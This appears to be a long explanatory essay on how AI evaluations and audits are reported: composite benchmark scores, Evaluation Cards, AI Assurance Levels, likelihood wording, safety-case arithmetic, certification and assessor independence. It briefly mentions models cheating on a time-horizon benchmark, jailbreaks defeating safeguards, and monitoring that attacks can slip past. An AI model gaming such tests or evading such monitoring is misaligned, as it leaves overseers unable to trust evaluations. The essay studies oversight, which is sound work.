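Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model that is good at mathematics is usually good at coding too, which is the best argument for a single scale.

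Composite indices are useful for following trends because errors on individual benchmarks partly cancel out when there are dozens of them. Few people would dispute that the leading models of 2026 are more capable than those of 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind ECI, uses the scale to forecast capabilities and detect sudden acceleration. Epoch AI calls the work "just an early attempt" and wants benchmark scores that are easier to compare.

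The argument is weaker for choosing between two models. If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks will rank two randomly chosen models in opposite orders roughly 23% of the time, and more often when the models are close rivals. Model age probably also explains part of the correlation, because newer models tend to beat older ones at almost everything, but buyers mostly compare models released within the same few months.

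An overall capability score can be a poor guide to safety even when it correlates strongly with specific abilities. A developer that rules out a dangerous capability because a model is weaker overall than an earlier one is assuming that the capability rises and falls with the overall score. It usually does, but additional training in biology could put a model with an ordinary overall score above the threshold for biological weapons. Ruling out that capability requires testing for it directly rather than relying on an average of 41 benchmarks.

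A capability scale is even less useful for judging how a model tends to behave. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked sixth on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index with a guessing rate of 92%, so a high rank does not guarantee caution. None of the index's nine current tests measures whether a model would help someone plan an attack. Greater capability can make a given weakness in a model's safeguards more dangerous, in which case a higher rank is a reason for more testing.

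### Evaluation Cards

One remedy is to keep the composite score but let readers trace it back to its parts. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, published in June, built a public database that does this. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, from which they extracted 730 recommendations, and interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations. Their system gives every score a path through up to five levels. The example is a GPT-5 score of 0.994 "on MATH", a label that could refer to several different tests:

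| Level | What it identifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | An index that combines benchmarks | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the test | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

For GPT-6.2 Astra, such a path would lead from the Intelligence Index to AA-Omniscience and then to the guessing rate, which is a separate metric. Each card also shows whether someone else could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether it can be compared with other scores, but Reuel and colleagues deliberately assign no grades.

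They applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the scores lacked at least one required detail of the setup. Ordinary benchmarks require only the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Tests of agents also require a plan and limits for the run, and none of the agent results had them. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the required details and the developers supplied none.

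Some of the missing details may be published elsewhere. Artificial Analysis, for example, lists its temperature settings on a methodology page, and a database that collects only scores could omit them. A reader who finds only the score still has to search for these details.

Reuel and colleagues could seldom check one source against another, because 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Of the 181 groups of results from several organisations, 52% contained results that differed by more than 5%. That threshold ignores sampling error, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

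The EvalEval Coalition, which develops the cards, doesn't try to determine which weights are right. Its guide, *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, lists "This model ranks #1" among the statements that its data cannot support.

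## AI Assurance Levels and other scales of confidence

Readers who trace a score to its source still have to decide how far to trust whoever reported it. METR needed a scope statement and a redaction summary to explain how closely it had examined Anthropic's evidence. An assurance scale is meant to convey this in a word or a number.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The levels describe how confident an auditor is in a conclusion about a company's safety and security. The proposal comes from people with an interest in more auditing. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Brundage had just founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits. Several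 co-authors work at organisations that test models, including METR.

### Four levels of audit

| Level | Time | Access and evidence | Example of a claim it permits | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on or off; the company's written statements; a few interviews | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
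| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals; samples of logs; records of computing power; interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests, and the company followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties; tampered hardware |
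| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; verified hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks its records, but assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor. Audits at these two levels can therefore reveal mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to reveal fraud.

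AAL-3 should catch most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues think that someone who expected the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat would not rely on it when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant for such cases. They drew on arms control treaty verification in designing AAL-4, because the auditing literature does not define a "very high assurance" level. They suggest that it could one day support an agreement between the US and China.

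An audit can also be right about everything the auditor examined and still mislead readers about the company. One cause is configuration drift, in which the company alters the system around the model but not the model itself. It might relax a filter, give the model a new tool, or send some users' requests to a different model at busy times. AAL-2 auditors check that the model they tested is the one the company deploys, and AAL-3 adds automatic monitoring for changes. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when one of them changes materially, though they acknowledge that there is no consensus on what counts as a material change.

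Other causes are unrelated to timing. An auditor may examine a company's flagship product but miss a riskier internal model, or find that the public API is secure while the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected server.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced systems, and expected it to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but that if companies and governments invested soon, AAL-3 would possibly become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly late that year. They estimate that an audit would cost $300,000–600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars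 a year for the top two levels, but call these estimates very uncertain.

### One claim at the lowest and highest levels

Suppose a company claims that its safeguards work as described. After an AAL-1 audit, an assessor could write:

> In three weeks of testing through the API, we found no basic failure in the safeguards on this version of the model. We relied on the company's statement that the public product uses the same settings.

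After an AAL-4 audit, the assessor could write:

> The safeguards the company described were running in every deployment from March to June and blocked the attacks we tried. We would have detected an attempt to switch them off or to hide a deployment without them, unless it used a method unknown to us.

The second statement has a higher claim ceiling because it covers every deployment and no longer depends on the company's word. But neither assessor can write that nobody will get past the safeguards, because even if an honest company deploys exactly the safeguards it described, a jailbreak that no one has thought of may still defeat them. Raising the level reduces doubt about the company's honesty much more than doubt about whether the technology works.

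Both statements also depend on how specific the description is. If the company promised only "robust safeguards", almost any filter would count as working as described, and years of inspection would not make the claim more informative.

### Likelihood and confidence in other fields

Financial auditors have long had a simpler scale. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (IAASB, 2013), the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts, sets out two levels, reasonable and limited. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion, for example that a company's emissions figures are correct in all material respects. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that they found nothing to suggest the figures are materially wrong. The AAL-1 example in the table has this negative form.

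Intelligence analysts and climate scientists use words for probability as well as words for confidence. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the US intelligence directive known as ICD 203, assigns a range to each of seven terms. So do Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, who wrote the rules for the UN's climate panel:

| ICD 203 term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
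|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

Under ICD 203, an analyst's confidence is separate from the likelihood of an event. It can depend on the amount and quality of the source material and on how well the analyst understands the subject. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An AI evaluator following this rule might write: "It is very unlikely (5–20%) that the model could help a novice make a known pathogen. We have low confidence in this judgement, because no novice has tried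 to make one with the model's help."

IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues state that readers should not interpret these levels as probabilities, and tell authors to give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, with some allowance for ranges based on expert judgement. In the novice example, an IPCC author would probably drop the 5–20% and write "limited evidence, medium agreement".

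For AI risk, I would not call either rule clearly better.

 

The ICD 203 rule gives a decision-maker a number even when the evidence is limited, as it often is when companies have to decide about a release. The IPCC rule prevents a guess from looking like a measurement, but the decision-maker then has to estimate the likelihood. Agreement is also hard to rate when only one outside team has seen the evidence, and two teams that run the same benchmark do not provide independent evidence.

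Likelihood and confidence are difficult to keep apart in practice. NIU (2024), a US National Intelligence University study written in 2019, gives the example of analysts who think one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow but have low confidence in that judgement. It calls this nonsensical, because anyone with such poor evidence should not be almost certain. It also found that ICD 203 had never defined the confidence levels. Agencies mostly agreed on the words "high", "moderate" and "low" but not on their criteria, and analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default.

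### How readers understand "likely"

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. When people saw only the words, their ranges overlapped with the official ranges by 32% on average. Adding the numbers in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised the overlap to 66%. A link to the official table helped much less.

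The measure was rather harsh because it penalised readers for giving a range narrower than the official one. A reader who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored only 60%, although that range lies inside the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalysed the data without this penalty and got scores of 51% for words alone and 82% with numbers in brackets. Readers understood more than the first analysis suggested, but adding the numbers helped about as much as before.

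Experts also disagree about what likelihood terms mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean a probability of 50% or less, and one put it at 8%. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed IPCC authors and found that their interpretations only partly matched the IPCC's guidance. These IPCC authors also gave wider probability ranges for the same likelihood term when it was paired with medium rather than high confidence, although the official range is the same for both.

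Official scales also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO. An 85% chance is "likely" on both of those scales and on the IPCC's, but "very likely" under ICD 203.

The choice of scale affects how readers interpret METR's November judgement that Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Under ICD 203, "unlikely" could mean a 40% chance that it could. Under the IPCC's scale, the chance would be at most about 33%, and might be 2%. A company might reasonably prepare very differently for a 2% chance and a 40% chance. METR could have made its meaning clearer by adding a range in brackets.

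### How doubt accumulates in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It starts with a top claim, such as that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate a probability for the top claim from the probabilities of the smaller ones.

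Suppose that an argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability has five steps:

1. The threat model covers the main routes to harm.
2. The tests measure the abilities that those routes require.
3. Elicitation brought out the model's full ability.
4. The graders scored the answers correctly.
5. The company deployed the version that the evaluators tested.

If each step has a 90% chance of being right and the steps are independent, the chance that all five are right is

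0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

So five steps that each sound fairly safe leave 59%. To reach 95% overall, each step would need about 99%.

The steps may not be independent. A rushed team could get several of them wrong at once, in which case the doubts overlap and the chance that all five are right is higher than 59%. It can't be higher than 90%, the chance for any single step. At the other extreme, each doubt might arise only when the others don't, and the five doubts of 10% would add up to 50%. Without knowing how the doubts are related, an assessor can say only that the answer lies between 50% and 90%. Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues used, offers both the product and the lower limit, which it calls the "sum of doubts". (They describe the sum as exact when the doubts are independent, but it is exact only when no two doubts can be true together.)

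Their example comes from a safety case about cyberattacks, which claims that the company can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This allows one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut the model down. Each step needs evidence and an assumption that the evidence is relevant, and a further assumption connects the steps to the main claim, making seven components. They gave the components invented probabilities of 60% to 90%. Multiplying these gave about 17%, while subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. Reaching 95% would take about 99.3% for every component, and these seven were only a small part of the full case.

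The conclusion can be true even if the argument for it fails, so a 17% chance that every step holds does not mean an 83% chance of disaster. For example, if detection took two days and the update took four, the company would miss one of its deadlines but still have the model offline within seven days.

The method can also penalise careful work, because each uncertain assumption a developer writes down lowers the result. A developer could therefore raise its score by leaving assumptions out. A second argument, however, can raise confidence considerably. If two chains each have a 59% chance of holding and are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.41², or about 83%. The gain would be much smaller if both chains relied on the model behaving normally during tests.

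Barrett and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether anyone can reach the very high probabilities that catastrophic risks would require. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, advise caution with absolute figures and recommend the calculation mainly for less critical systems. The numbers are more useful for deciding what to investigate next. In the cyber example, resolving a doubt about detection would raise the result from 17% to 25%, while resolving one about shutting down the model would raise it only to 20%. That comparison can be informative even if all the starting values are somewhat wrong.

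### Levels mistaken for grades

A company that advertises an "AAL-3 audit" may lead customers to think its model scored three out of four for safety. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that safeguards are very poor. Yet their own examples are mostly favourable, because they expect companies to fix problems before the auditor publishes. If that happens often, readers will mostly see high levels alongside favourable findings, and may reasonably start to treat a high level as a sign that the findings are favourable.

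The name "AI Assurance Level" (AAL) makes confusion more likely because it resembles Anthropic's "AI Safety Level" (ASL). ASL-3 indicates stricter protections for a more dangerous model, while AAL-3 indicates a more thorough audit. Computer security specialists also already use AAL for "Authenticator Assurance Level", which concerns how securely people log in.

A level also combines time, access, methods and independence, so it has some of the problems of a composite score. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic included interviews and internal records, as an AAL-2 audit would, but METR did not test the unreleased models, and a single number would not show that difference. A thorough audit can also leave the auditor uncertain, since months of access may turn up conflicting evidence. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state the scope, exclusions and reasoning as well as the level, and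 readers need that information to interpret the level.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, sorts outside assessments by purpose instead. Assessors can check the developer's own tests (confirmation), apply their own methods (robustness), or add expertise that the developer lacks (supplementation). These labels describe the kind of work the assessor did, but "confirmation" has a similar flaw, because it sounds as though the assessor agreed with the developer even when the review found claims that went beyond the data.

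### False precision and vague words

Critics of numerical confidence have a point that reporting "59%" would suggest knowledge nobody has. If each of the five steps could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 95%, the product could be between 44% and 77%. Reporting a range solves most of this problem, provided the assessor explains where it came from. Barrett and colleagues suggest having several language models play a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities, which makes the process easier to repeat. But models trained on similar data may share the same mistakes, so their estimates could be repeatable and still be wrong.

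Replacing the numbers with words creates a different problem. If an evaluator writes that a model "may" have a dangerous capability, no later discovery can prove the statement wrong. Probability ranges can be tested against outcomes over many judgements. If an evaluator gives 80–95% to a hundred predictions and only half come true, readers know to discount the next one. Catastrophes are too rare to provide such a record, but evaluators could build one on smaller questions, such as whether outsiders will find a universal jailbreak within a month of release.

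The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried to combine the two approaches in 1976. According to NIU, its analysts gave the probability that a judgement was valid as a percentage and their confidence in the sources as a letter. The agency dropped the experiment, but some of its later reports still expressed probabilities as percentages or chances out of ten.

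## Outside assessment and the language of certification

AI Assurance Levels describe how thoroughly an outside auditor has checked a company, and in autumn 2026 six large AI companies promised to hire one. They did so in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred term for AI), a two-page document signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

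1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that models don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
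4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the external assessor.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, although its text says legislation might eventually make sense.

Each company agreed in December to hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An auditor who starts on time may therefore wait up to a month for the standards. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

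Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai has a commercial interest in stricter rules because she runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, but she is right that the accord leaves these points open.

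None of the four layers makes the assessor's report public, either, or prevents a company from privately hiring several assessors and mentioning only the best result. If a company with weak controls has a 20% chance of getting a favourable report from any one assessor, and the assessors' mistakes are independent, then hiring five gives it a chance of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of getting at least one favourable report.

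### Evaluators, auditors and certifiers

"Auditor or evaluator" covers two different jobs. The field that checks products and organisations against requirements is called conformity assessment, and the international standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines most of its vocabulary. In paraphrase:

| Term | Meaning | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment | Demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements | Any of the next three activities |
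| Audit | Gathering information about something and judging objectively how far it fulfils specified requirements | Checking whether a company followed its own release rules |
| Certification | A third party's formal statement that something fulfils specified requirements | A certificate for a company's system of managing AI risk |
| Accreditation | A third party's formal statement that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent at a specific kind of assessment | Approval of the firm that issues those certificates |

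In AI, "evaluation" usually means a planned test. ISO's standard for product certifiers uses the word more broadly, to cover all the work of choosing and gathering evidence before anyone makes a decision. An evaluator can report that a model scored 47% even if there is no requirement to compare the score with. An auditor needs a requirement, and a certifier must also make a yes-or-no decision. Accreditation applies only to the assessor, so a favourable report from an accredited firm does not make a model "accredited".

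Many software companies advertise that they are "SOC 2 certified", but a SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, and there is no SOC 2 certificate. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period of months.

The accord's third layer, which covers whether controls are "working", needs a similar distinction. Suppose a company uses software to flag dangerous requests and staff to review them. An auditor who samples 60 flagged requests and finds that staff handled all of them properly can be 95% confident that staff mishandle fewer than about 5% of flagged requests. But the sample doesn't cover dangerous requests that the software missed. To estimate those, the auditor would have to plant dangerous requests and count how many get through, and the result would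 apply only to the kinds of attack the auditor thought of. An auditor who carefully checked only flagged requests could therefore report that "the monitoring is working" even if most attacks went unnoticed.

### What a certificate presupposes

Certification works well for some technology. NIST, for example, runs a programme with Canada that certifies cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data. A published standard sets the requirements, an accredited laboratory tests the module by a fixed procedure, the certificate names a particular module and version, and it normally expires after five years. All four conditions are hard to meet for a frontier model.

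There are no agreed requirements for certification. "Safe" is too vague to test, and developers write the capability thresholds that come closest to testable requirements and can change them. Google DeepMind, for instance, removed a numerical example from one of its thresholds. If a certifier checked only that a company followed its own policy, the company could make the certificate easier to earn by weakening the policy.

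It is also hard to define what a certificate covers. A certificate for Claude Fable 5 alone would not have covered the older model that answered flagged prompts in Anthropic's apps. A certifier could list the model version, filters, tools and settings, but if the company adjusted its filters a week later, it would be selling a system the certifier had never tested. A certificate for "Claude" would not become outdated in this way, but it would not identify a particular system.

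A valid test method should lead two competent laboratories to the same verdict. Suppose certification required a time horizon of less than 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass if cheating counted as failure, because METR's estimate was then 11.3 hours, but it would fail under either of the other two scoring rules. Verifying that failures are rare is also difficult, because it takes so many trials. By the 3/*n* rule, a laboratory would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to show that a model gives a harmful response less than once in 100,000 requests.

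The period of validity is the least predictable of the four, because a model can become more dangerous without changing, for example when someone publishes a new jailbreak or better software for running it as an agent. The EU's AI Act allows certificates for some high-risk systems to last four or five years, with a new assessment after a substantial modification. The reassessment requirement suits changes the provider makes but not discoveries by outsiders. Desai describes a joint offering with a shorter cycle from the company AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' association. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting.

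Narrower claims about an AI company are much easier to certify:

| Claim | Requirements | Object | Method | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is safe | None agreed | Model or whole system? | None adequate | Unknown |
| The company's management of AI meets ISO/IEC 42001 | A published standard | Policies, roles and processes | Audit | Usually three years, with yearly checks |
| The developer ran the tests its policy requires | The developer's policy | One model version and its records | Audit of logs | Until the model or policy changes |

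Anthropic obtained the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Four months later it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. This was compatible with the certificate, which meant that Anthropic had an organised way of managing AI risks but did not measure how large those risks were. A customer who saw only the word "certified" might not have realised this.

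### How assessors word their limits

Government institutes avoid certification language. Since its founding in 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute (originally the AI Safety Institute) has said that it is not a regulator and that its evaluations do not aim to designate any system as "safe". In December 2024, it and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint report on OpenAI's o1 and called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Reports from NIST, which houses CAISI, also carry a standard notice that naming a product does not imply recommendation or endorsement.

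The UK institute's disclaimer is more informative than NIST's because it addresses what the institute's evaluations can establish. NIST uses much the same notice when a paper mentions a brand of microscope, so readers can't learn from it how well anyone can test AI.

Disclaimers only partly limit how companies use the results. A developer can truthfully write that two governments tested its model before release, and many readers will assume that both approved it. An institute could reduce this risk by putting its most important limitation in the same sentence as the finding. A company that quoted the sentence would then have to keep the limitation or visibly cut it.

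Two American assessors take different approaches to certification. The AI Assurance Lab at UMass Chan Medical School limits its findings to the version it tested and states that it does not certify products. UL, best known for its safety marks on electrical goods, uses a 100-point scheme to award a mark for an AI product's transparency.

A mark is easier to use than a technical report, and a hospital comparing 20 products may not have anyone to read 20 reports. However, a transparency mark records how much a company discloses about its product, and someone who has seen UL's safety mark on a toaster could easily take it as a sign that the product is safe. Scoring by points also lets strengths hide weaknesses, as other composite scores do.

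The medical school's wording is less likely to mislead, but it leaves more work to the buyer. If the vendor updates the product every month, the hospital has to find out whether the tested version is still the one on sale.

### AEF-1 and conflicts of interest

Careful wording is of little use if the assessor had a reason to reach a favourable conclusion. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, addresses this in AEF-1, a 19-page standard with minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. METR and SecureBio both use it. The evaluator completes a checklist, which readers can compare with the report. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes several of the conditions:

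- The company that provides the AI system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
- The evaluator must disclose any stake that a competitor of the company holds in it.
- The evaluator must state whether any staff on the evaluation *simultaneously* work for the company or its direct competitors.

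Bak-Coleman, a researcher, published his criticism on 3 December 2026. He mainly objects to the word "simultaneously", because an evaluator could have left the company last month, or have a job offer from it, and still answer "no". Scientific journals normally ask about recent years as well, and *PNAS* covers the previous 48 months. He also thinks AEF-1 pays too little attention to relatives, friends and colleagues, and to donors who own shares in AI companies.

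His clearest case is METR's autumn assessment of AI research at Anthropic. The checklist recorded "no" for simultaneous employment, although one evaluator had discussed a job with the company. The answer was accurate, and readers learned about the discussions only because METR disclosed more than the question required.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is a stronger example of the gap. A contributor had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies the report covered, but Bak-Coleman found no mention of this in its AEF-1 checklist. In another of his examples, a former OpenAI consultant who was listed as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card later co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o for the research organisation Transluce. These examples show that a checklist can miss relevant ties, but they don't show that the ties changed any findings.

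A different conflict arises when an assessor has ties to a competitor of the company it assesses. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that the research company Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still has that stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not bar the arrangement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He contrasts AEF-1 with the procedures of two American heart associations, under which a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

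In AEF-1's defence, its general duty to disclose relevant conflicts is broader than its checklist. A pending job offer is plainly a relevant conflict, so hiding one would arguably violate the standard even if no question mentioned it. The standard also sets minimum conditions, which evaluators may exceed. People involved in the forum had pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1 after he published an earlier post about their ties to the industry. They do not appear to have published a reply to his criticism of the standard.

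The general duty to disclose conflicts is incomplete because it leaves evaluators to decide which of their own conflicts are relevant. Asking them about employment, consulting and job offers over the past few years would fix much of this with little effort. The answers might also show that many evaluators have worked for AI companies, which is hard to avoid when those companies hold much of the field's expertise. Disclosure lets readers take such ties into account without excluding everyone who has them.

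An evaluator who publishes harsh findings may not get access to the developer's next model. METR has acknowledged this risk, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't remove the pressure it creates. Disclosing this pressure doesn't remove it. Someone other than the developer would have to guarantee access, for example through a law or a contract covering several future models.

### Standard claims or accredited assessors first

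Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing, because there are few standardised claims to verify. Accounting rules define revenue, but no comparable rules define "adequate control of a misaligned model", so if two auditors disagreed about it, neither could show that the other was wrong.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a related problem in its title. Companies have promised to let outsiders see their operations, but access is only an opportunity to collect evidence, and someone still has to make sure the results are useful. METR spent a long time at Anthropic, yet its estimate of the speed-up there remained highly uncertain, partly because the benchmark scores it already had could be interpreted in several ways.

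Others want to establish now who is fit to assess AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, has proposed a clearinghouse and supports accreditation. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, defined criteria and independent review of the assessors' work. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then audits them.

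Financial auditing shows why this matters. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Andersen approved Enron accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Andersen was fully licensed, so the example supports Desai's rules on conflicts of interest more than accreditation.

There is also an economic argument for acting early. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. A limited or a moderate audit would satisfy the accord, and by Brundage and colleagues' estimates the limited one costs at least $400,000 less. If customers can't tell the two apart, companies will usually choose the cheaper audit. A-LIGN, like Schellman,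 would probably benefit from rules that keep out cheaper rivals.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because assessing an AI company involves different kinds of work. Desai herself distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, from assurance professionals, who know how to check governance and internal controls. Checking whether a company kept its test logs or fixed a reported flaw is familiar work with fairly clear criteria, and an accreditation body could judge whether a firm does it well. Cotra's objection is much stronger for judgements about what a model might do. Accrediting a firm to make those judgements would require a procedure it could follow consistently, and the field doesn't have one.

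Accreditation that ignored this difference could do harm. A client might ask a firm accredited to check records for an opinion on whether a model is dangerous, and readers would see the same accreditation on that opinion as on the firm's reports about records. The accreditation therefore has to name the activity it covers, as ISO/IEC 17000 already requires, and reports have to name that activity too.

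In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025), the British government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms. It favoured starting with professionals because the standards needed for the other two options were still immature. It planned to form a group to develop a code of ethics and describe the skills assessors need, and it announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Professionals can be trained before everyone agrees on a method, but a qualified professional using a poor method can still reach a wrong conclusion.

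### Audits required by law

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) describes proposals legislators could consider besides a general duty to hire an auditor: audits of particular uses of AI, private organisations that certify models against specific claims, a single testing body, government approval before release, and assessors embedded in companies. It warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. Certification could protect companies in this way if courts treated a certificate as proof that a company had taken reasonable care.

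Its example of a badly designed audit law is New York City's 2021 requirement that automated hiring tools be audited for bias. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, which applies only to tools that play a large enough part in a hiring decision. Employers largely judge for themselves whether their tools do, and outsiders can't tell an employer with no such tool from one that ignored the law.

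Illinois will apply a similar duty to frontier AI under a law signed in July. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Unlike the accord, it makes these audits a legal obligation. An annual audit can't keep up with models that companies replace every few months, so it is better suited to checking how a company runs its safety work than to clearing each release.

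The requirements will matter as much as the auditors. If auditors check companies mainly against the companies' own safety frameworks, they could accurately report full compliance with a framework that commits the company to very little. SaferAI's median score for these frameworks was 18%.
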